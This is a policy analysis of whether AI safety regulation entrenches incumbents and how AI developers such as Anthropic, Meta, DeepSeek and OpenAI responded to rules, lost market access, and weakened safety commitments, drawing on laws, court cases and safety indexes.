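The queue would hurt every developer that had to join it, including Anthropic. Sacks's claim about capture, by contrast, is that strict rules would hurt start-ups and open-source developers because only Anthropic could easily comply. If Anthropic has captured the government, it has gained little from doing so thus far. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's own Fable 5 model.

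*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though each has to follow food safety and labour rules. He concedes that big chains find compliance easier. The comparison is also a little weak because a restaurant costs far less to start than a frontier AI company, and losing a few of 3,000 restaurants to paperwork would matter less than losing one of about five frontier AI companies.

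Open-weight developers fear rules that closed labs would find easier to meet. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a world of only closed models would probably leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's geopolitical rivals, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. He also complained that Apple's control of its phones had limited what Meta could build.

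The White House's exemption for open-weight models didn't satisfy all their developers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the exemption might help companies that were catching up, by giving them fewer obstacles, but that some developers feared customers would switch to government-approved closed models.

These companies also couldn't read the rules, because the White House decided not to publish them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". This complaint seems fair whatever the rules contain. A start-up can't plan around a threshold it has never seen, while the companies in the room can. It also weakens one of Amodei's better arguments. Amodei wrote in August that fair and objective institutions can spread power out, much as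 courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. A court that kept its laws secret would not do this very well. (Amodei supported what he had heard of the White House's approach but said he would have to see the details.)

The investor Gavin Baker, whose podcast comments prompted Amodei's August post, thought that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres. Such opposition would raise costs for the whole industry, so his complaint is more about Anthropic's influence than about favouritism. Baker also repeated a story that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense".

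### Whether the exemptions protect small firms

People outside Anthropic can check who would have to comply with its proposals, though they can't check its motives. Amodei says the company tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow down frontier labs and help smaller competitors. His main example is SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. He says it completely exempts companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

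Start-ups had rejected this sort of defence before he made it. In January, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) noted that they dispute that revenue thresholds free them from heavier compliance burdens.

The text of the laws mostly supports Amodei, though "completely" is too strong. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. But SB 53 also requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, whatever its revenue, to publish a report when it releases the model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents.

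Few start-ups will train a model using 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁵ calculations would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to it. The Act has no revenue threshold for those duties.

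The next table applies the thresholds to four invented companies.

| Company | SB 53 and RAISE, main duties | Anthropic's June proposal | EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up that adapts other people's models, $20 million revenue | No | No | No |
| Growing lab: 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, $100 million revenue, $300 million on research | No | No | Yes |
| Rich newcomer: 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, no revenue, $1.5 billion on research | No | Yes | Yes |
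| Incumbent: 10²⁷ calculations, $50 billion revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Well-funded newcomers have the best reason to complain about Anthropic's proposal. A company trying to reach the frontier has to spend heavily before it earns anything, and Anthropic's spending test would subject it to the rules at that stage. Cesar Fernandez, an Anthropic executive, said it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the threshold, but WIRED replied that a handful of promising ones arguably could. Anthropic itself would probably have been exempt in 2023, when it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, but probably not for much longer, given how fast its spending has grown.

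Even if the newcomer came under the rules, complying might not cost it much. Suppose testing and auditing cost $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its August pace of $65 billion a year, and 1.3% of the newcomer's research budget. The burden is unequal, but it would hardly put the newcomer out of business. A delay could be far worse, because the newcomer spends $125 million a month and has nothing to sell until the model is out. Sacks's worry about queues therefore looks better founded than the worry about the price of tests.

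The rules could also affect companies below the thresholds indirectly. A bank, for example, might write the same requirements into its contracts with every supplier. A start-up that builds its product on a frontier lab's model would have to wait if a regulator delayed that model. A start-up may also doubt that the thresholds will stay where they are. In 2025 a committee of the California Assembly set SB 53's revenue threshold at $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The next year it proposed a threshold ten times lower, with an annual review of who was covered.

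Open-weight developers have a stronger case for complaint. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would judge how dangerous a model is with its safeguards in place. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so such a model could get a worse result than a closed model with the same abilities. The open model's developer also couldn't obey an order to restrict it after release, so the regulator would have to be stricter beforehand.

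This difference reflects a real difference in risk, so it is hard to call it regulatory capture. It would still burden the companies whose cheap models take business from the leaders. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights and address their specific risks, but a rule that does both will be difficult to write for a model close to the frontier.

One small provision of Anthropic's framework looks like protection for incumbents. It would create channels for covered developers to report distillation to the government and to each other. This has a public purpose, since stolen capabilities can be a security problem. But the channels would also help the largest labs defend their products against cheaper imitations, and smaller labs would be left out.

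### Whether pacing would let challengers catch up

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported that critics expected a slowdown to strengthen the frontier labs just as many others were trying to catch up. Even some people who want regulation distrust the source of the idea. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

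Amodei had answered this in August. He wrote that pacing would slow only the very best models, not those catching up, which would hurt the frontier labs' business and help challengers. But he described this as Anthropic's preferred way of carrying out the July letter, so other signatories may have wanted something else. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because leaders lose some commercial advantage if challengers catch up. Perhaps he meant in September that no frontier lab would lose ground to another. A start-up would want to know whether a law would leave challengers free to catch up.

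Whether a limit applies only to the leaders or to everyone greatly affects a challenger's chance of catching up. Suppose a challenger is a year behind and the leaders slow to half their normal speed. The challenger catches up in two years if it can continue at full speed, but never does if the same limit applies to everyone. Slowing only the leaders resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

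Even the first arrangement might disappoint a challenger's investors, because once the challenger caught up, the limit would bind it too and stop it from overtaking. The patent-race models suggest that such a rule might lead some challengers to quit, unless the market was large enough to reward several companies at the frontier.

The speed limit in Amodei's November essay could be a particular problem for a small lab with a good idea, because using AI to do AI research is one of the few ways such a lab might overtake a much richer one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version on itself. Under that version, a lab that finished a new model every two months would have to do its research with the previous model almost a quarter of the time. A challenger would gain from a limit that applied only to frontier models, but it could lose its best chance of overtaking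 them if the limit applied to the method wherever anyone used it.

According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Both run labs that Anthropic was beating at the time, so their response fits Amodei's claim that pacing helps those who are behind. But both would probably have a say in any agreement, so their approval isn't evidence of how pacing looks to a company without one.

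The White House's voluntary system already gives open-weight challengers a modest advantage. When the best Chinese open models are two or three months behind, a 30-day hold on a closed model could use up a third to a half of its lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers can do other pre-launch work during the review. But Axios reported that the system would limit employees' access to the model in that period, which would also make it harder for the developer to use the model for its own research.

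### What Europe's privacy law did to small companies

The best evidence about whether safety rules entrench incumbents comes from privacy regulation. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018, and economists have counted companies before and after that date.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. Four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%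 would score 3,000. If those shares became 48%, 30%, 16% and 6%, the score would rise by about 17%.

Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. But both overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, the group regulators watched most closely.

New companies may have suffered more. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps, and that half as many new ones appeared in the following quarters. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so some of those that never appeared would probably have become popular.

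These results support the critics' general suspicion that regulation can hurt small firms without anyone intending it. They apply less directly to SB 53 or Anthropic's proposal, because the GDPR covers companies of almost any size, while an AI start-up that is exempt from a rule doesn't pay to comply with it. The results are a better warning about the EU's AI Act, whose strictest duties on general-purpose models have no revenue threshold.

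Still, part of the damage to small vendors came from the websites' own choices about which vendors to keep using, and an exemption would not stop customers from making similar choices. A hospital could choose a closed model that the government has reviewed over an open one that it hasn't, even though no law required it to. The open-weight developers who worried about the White House's exemption therefore have some evidence for their concern.

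The app developers in this episode either left the market or never entered it. If AI start-ups respond the same way, a badly designed rule will reduce the number of challengers rather than make them more reckless. That would harm competition, but it is a different danger from broken safety agreements.

The appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups for its *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022). Half expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering stopping AI development or leaving the EU. About a third thought the Act would classify their systems as high-risk, compared with the 5–15% that the European Commission had assumed.

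The 16% amounts to about 18 companies, which were only considering a move. They answered more than a year before the EU settled the Act's final text. A founder who hopes to soften a bill also has good reason to mention leaving. The app study is stronger evidence because it records what developers did. A start-up that later moved to California might have gone for the investors there, so showing that the Act caused departures would require a comparison with similar companies it didn't affect.

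### What the aggrieved companies did

The industry's objections to the White House order helped cut the government's time with each frontier model from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30. Companies that can help weaken a rule before it is adopted have less need to break it later. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Trump was due to sign the 90-day version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry, including from Sacks. He signed the 30-day version in June.

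In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies also lobbied openly, signing a letter that asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. The signatories included the head of Mistral, a French lab that is probably Europe's strongest AI developer. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, even though it wanted the AI Act postponed. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral is only one case, but the distinction between a grievance and a challenge would lead us to expect a developer like it to complain about the law and still sign the code. Mistral had little to lose by complaining, and signing gave it a simpler way to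 satisfy regulators in its home market.

Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), signed the chapter on safety and security, which is meant to prevent disasters, but not the other two. It objected to the code as a whole and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta, which stayed out of the safety commitments too, is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, while critics of regulatory capture usually have small developers in mind.

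Meta's refusal to join the code was lawful but left most of its obligations in place. The company still has to comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Both companies then signed the White House accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls. Meta's view of safety rules is very unlikely to have changed enough in a year to explain why it signed. More likely, it signed because the accord required less, as Barrett's larger treaties do, since it had no legal force, and because a public refusal would have annoyed the president.

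In the main legal challenge to a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

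No rival lab brought the case, which isn't surprising because companies outside a slowdown can benefit from it, as they can from a cartel. The US Supreme Court reasoned in *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) that rivals can't claim damages for a conspiracy to raise prices because they stand to gain from it. A start-up might resent a slowdown among the leading labs because it makes them look responsible, but still welcome the extra time.

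The companies argued in public, lobbied, wrote letters or declined to sign, and the subscribers went to court. Meta's refusal counts as staying out, and xAI's partial signature as partly staying out. None of these actions was defection, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the smaller companies had joined no safety agreement they could break, and the larger ones had easier ways to get what they wanted.

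Those easier methods may soon work less well in the United States. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the September accord legal force. If it does, Meta and xAI will face penalties for breaking promises that were easy to make.

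## Lost market access: what developers did when customers or countries were closed to them

In February 2026 the US government began shutting Anthropic out of military work because the company would not drop two restrictions on how its models could be used. Anthropic could have kept the customer by giving up a safeguard, whereas the usual worry is that a developer will cut corners on safety after losing customers, to make up for the loss.

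### Anthropic and the defence department

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

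In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the department's head, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

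In response, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic stood to lose far more from other customers than from the department. Its agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of August. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner had already moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Rivals could easily step in, since the Pentagon had also hired OpenAI, Google and the maker of the Grok chatbot in 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW.

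Anthropic was angry at first. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater". Anthropic then apologised for the message and said it had no interest in escalating the dispute. It sued in two courts on 9 March, but it kept trying to win the government back. In April, with both cases under way, it was briefing officials on its new Mythos model. It also gave government partners access and helped secure important software at no cost to national security customers.

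It also kept both restrictions. (Anthropic revised its general safety policy that February, but that policy didn't cover military use.)

The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. In August she struck down the president's ban, the ban on contractors and one of the two designations, because she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided on 20 November,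 when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing.

In late November, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for their other work, but not for use in the department's own systems. It said the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had a reason to give the courts a large figure, but it also warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

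The two courts also disagreed about why the government closed the market, which affects the lesson for other developers. The appeals court held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If so, a developer can keep the customer by signing. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. She added that signing wouldn't have prevented the exclusion, because government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If she is right, a developer would do better to keep its objections private, and one that had already spoken out would gain little by accepting the terms.

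Neither lesson encourages developers to insist on safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic was also better placed to refuse than most developers, because it had plenty of other customers and a reputation for caution to protect. A start-up that depended on defence contracts might well have signed.

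### A shutdown that led to more safeguards

Four months later, the government restricted Anthropic's market access to get a safeguard strengthened. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). It did this to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

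The reason was a report in which Amazon claimed to have jailbroken Fable, getting around the safeguards on its cybersecurity abilities. Derek B. Johnson of CyberScoop reported that Anthropic agreed to add new guardrails and classifiers, which are automatic filters for forbidden requests. The department first let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after Anthropic made a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

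Anthropic would probably have fixed a serious jailbreak anyway, so the shutdown may only have made it act faster or go further. Still, the government had a specific complaint that Anthropic could address, and the models were back on sale within three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic therefore had less reason to feel singled out than it had in February.

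Anthropic held firm in February but gave way in June, when the government wanted something Anthropic was already inclined to do. The difference therefore doesn't show that Anthropic valued its newest models more than its military customers. The two disputes show that market access pushes a developer towards whatever the people who control the market want, which may be fewer safeguards.

### Chinese models and Chinese customers

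Governments began restricting DeepSeek's chatbot within weeks after it became famous in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices early that year, and the Czech Republic barred it from state bodies in July. The app was free, so DeepSeek lost users and prestige more than revenue. The bans also didn't stop other companies from offering its models. Microsoft and Amazon had put R1 on their cloud services by the end of January, and anyone could download the model.

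The Czech government banned DeepSeek because it worried that a Chinese company would have to cooperate with the Chinese state. DeepSeek couldn't remove that worry by testing its models more carefully, so the ban gave it no reason to test them more. It kept publishing its models' weights after the bans, so its release policy doesn't show that they made it more or less careful.

DeepSeek told Italy's privacy authority that it didn't operate in the country and that European law didn't apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop handling Italians' data. A few weeks later, in February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the privacy regulator's advice and admitted that it had neglected parts of Korean privacy law. It changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed after about ten weeks. The company's nationality can't fully explain its defiance in Italy, since it cooperated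 in South Korea. It may have learned from the Italian order.

American labs have closed markets too. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024, and Chinese companies, including Alibaba, quickly offered to move those customers to their own models. In September 2025 Anthropic refused to serve any company that was more than half Chinese-owned, wherever it was based. Amodei put the revenue lost by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party at "several hundred million dollars", more than the maximum value of the defence agreement.

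Anthropic chose this loss, so it has no grievance. Its choice shows that a developer will sometimes give up a lot of money for a policy it believes in, though this policy also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to distil Claude. The customers who lost access do have a grievance. A Chinese-owned software firm in Singapore can't regain access by using Claude more responsibly, because Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the firm. The firm has good reason to switch to a Chinese model, and if it does, Anthropic will have no influence over what it does with that model.

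### Threats to leave Europe

Technology companies often threaten to leave big markets that impose rules, but they rarely do. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

In March 2023, Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. It could bear losing one country for a month, but the Italian authority's concerns could easily have spread to the rest of the EU.

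Companies are more willing to withhold a single product than to leave a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-interpreting Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. It continued to run Facebook and Instagram there, and launched a text-only version of its AI assistant in Europe the following year. Apple also held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, blaming EU competition law, and released most of them there in 2025.

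Older disputes over news followed the same pattern. Google threatened in January 2021 to withdraw its search engine from Australia if it had to pay publishers, but it stayed and signed deals with them. Meta blocked news in Canada in August 2023 over a similar law, and was still blocking it two years later. Search is Google's main business, while news was a small part of what people did on Facebook. Companies seem to carry out these threats when they would lose little by doing so.

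Google's departure from mainland China in 2010 is a rare example of a company giving up a large market. It stopped censoring its search results there and moved the service to Hong Kong. Although it had left on principle, Google was tempted to compromise some years later and secretly worked on a censored search engine for China. It abandoned the project after its employees protested.

Most of these disputes concerned privacy, competition or payments to publishers. They show how companies bargain over access, but not whether a company would accept an expensive safety measure to stay in Europe.

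### When a closed market stops restraining a developer

The AI cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Case | Who closed the market | What the developer lost | What it did | Effect on its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the US military, 2026 | Defence department | Military work and some other customers | Sued, and kept working with other agencies | Kept both restrictions |
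| Anthropic's newest models, June 2026 | Commerce Department | All sales of two models for under three weeks | Negotiated | Added safeguards |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek, on the privacy regulator's advice | New downloads for about ten weeks | Changed its privacy policy | Better privacy protection |
| DeepSeek and Czech state bodies, 2025 | Czech government | Official users | Carried on as before | No clear change |
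| Anthropic and Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | Anthropic | Several hundred million dollars | Accepted the loss | No clear change |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI, after the privacy authority's order | Italian users for four weeks | Met the authority's conditions | Better privacy protection |
| Meta's image models in the EU, 2024 | Meta | European users of those models | Withheld the models | No clear change |

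In three of these cases, a regulator objected to something the developer could fix, and the developer improved its safeguards and regained its market. Only one of the three involved a dangerous capability, so the only evidence here that market access makes frontier labs more careful about serious risks is Anthropic's three weeks in June.

Whether a ban removes a developer's reason to follow a country's rules depends on how much revenue it cuts off and how likely the developer is to win that revenue back. Suppose a developer earns 30 a year in a country that requires safety tests costing 10 a year. As long as it can sell there, it will pay for the tests. If the government bans it only from official devices, which bring in 5, it will keep testing to protect the other 25. If the ban covers the whole country, testing is worthwhile only if it gives the developer more than a one-in-three chance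 of getting back in. If the ban looks permanent, the developer has no commercial reason to test for that country.

The ban changes little if the developer's other markets require the same tests. But if the ban is total and seems permanent, and the developer's other customers don't ask for the same precautions, it can drop the tests and rely on sales to them.

No developer in the table has clearly become less careful after meeting all these conditions. A Chinese lab that the United States had banned completely because of its nationality would come close. It could still sell at home and publish its weights for the rest of the world, but it would no longer have American customers to reassure. Moonshot did have such customers to reassure when it left cyberattack material out of its training data.

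Anthropic's exclusion from the defence department's systems also comes fairly close, but there the loss of restraint favoured safety, because once the department had carried out its threat, it had little leverage left to make Anthropic drop the two restrictions. The department could still buy from suppliers with fewer objections, so Anthropic's refusal protected its own principles more than it limited what the military could do with AI.

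Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Before it does so for one of the riskiest models, it can accept the developer's promise to reduce the danger and make that promise binding. This gives the developer a way to keep its market, which the Czech ban did not. This power would work best on a closed lab with many paying European customers, since a developer that gives its weights away may earn little in Europe and couldn't recall them.

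## Who has weakened or broken safety commitments

If grievance makes developers less reliable, the companies with the most to complain about should have the worst records on safety. Four kinds of conduct can look like bad faith, and they need to be kept apart:

- Breach: a developer breaks a promise that is still in force.
- Revision: it changes the promise, usually by publishing a new version of its own policy.
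- Staying out: it never makes the promise.
- Poor practice: it does little about safety, whatever it has promised.

Only breaking a commitment counts as defection. Revising one does not, though it can do just as much harm, nor does carelessness, even over years, by a developer that never made a commitment.

### The 2026 safety index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

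| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are subject to US chip controls, the most serious grievance any of these companies has. They average 0.74, but xAI and Mistral, which face no such controls, average only 0.49. Distance from the frontier predicts a company's score better than chip controls do, since the three leading labs took the top three places.

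The scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. The four companies that didn't answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, got the lowest scores. Careless companies may be less likely to answer surveys, or the experts may have had less to give them credit for. The index also counts whether a company signed certain voluntary agreements, so it partly treats not signing as poor practice. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also pointed out that several of the experts are well known for their worries about advanced AI.

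The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies with the highest grades, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. A count of weakened pledges makes the companies that promised least look better than they are, because a company can't weaken a pledge it never made. The index similarly overrates the companies that publish most.

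### How companies treated their earlier promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether sixteen companies had kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers.

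The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did particularly badly on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company could have protected its weights well without disclosing how.

The top six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Well-placed companies may keep more of their promises, or they may just have more staff to write about them. Apple fits neither account very well, since it is enormously rich and nobody had shut it out of anything. (It signed only in July 2024, so it also had much less time than the others.)

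Companies have also been rewriting their safety frameworks, which set out how they will test and control dangerous models. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of successive versions. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By a strict standard, the companies' own accounts did not identify 64% of the significant changes, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

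A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu checked about 40% of it, so another researcher might get somewhat different figures, but the shift toward weaker commitments is clear enough. Seven companies had revised their frameworks: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. US chip controls had not cut off any of them, so companies evidently don't need that grievance to weaken their commitments.

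### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and listed the safeguards each one required. If a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause the model's development and release.

The pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without similar safeguards. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Many people still thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

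Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments". The tougher measures, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, are now recommendations to the industry.

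Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model is being careful, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most worrying situation according to the race models. The promise might also not apply in a close race against a careful but secretive rival, because Anthropic might lack strong evidence that the rival is being careful.

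Anthropic said it gave up the pledge because of a "collective action problem". It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic wrote in the policy itself that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was giving up the pledge in anticipation of pressure from careless rivals.

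Anthropic's other reason is more persuasive. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said the old one put enormous pressure on staff to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous pause. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But it is dangerous to rely on a promise that gives a company a reason to fool itself about its models.

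Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and thought it better for the company to admit its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep. But they feared that other developers would copy the weaker promise and not the new reports.

This was a revision, since Anthropic published the new text and recorded the changes as its rules required. Its position is harder to defend under the commitments that leading companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Those companies promised that, in extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Nobody has the authority to decide whether a company that rewrites its thresholds has kept that promise.

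Grievance is a poor explanation for the revision. The US defence department gave Anthropic its ultimatum over military use on the day the new policy took effect, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic then kept the two restrictions the department wanted removed, despite serious consequences. It yielded to expected competition but not to a government that was treating it as an enemy, roughly the opposite of what a simple theory of grievance would predict.

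### Safeguards that depend on rivals

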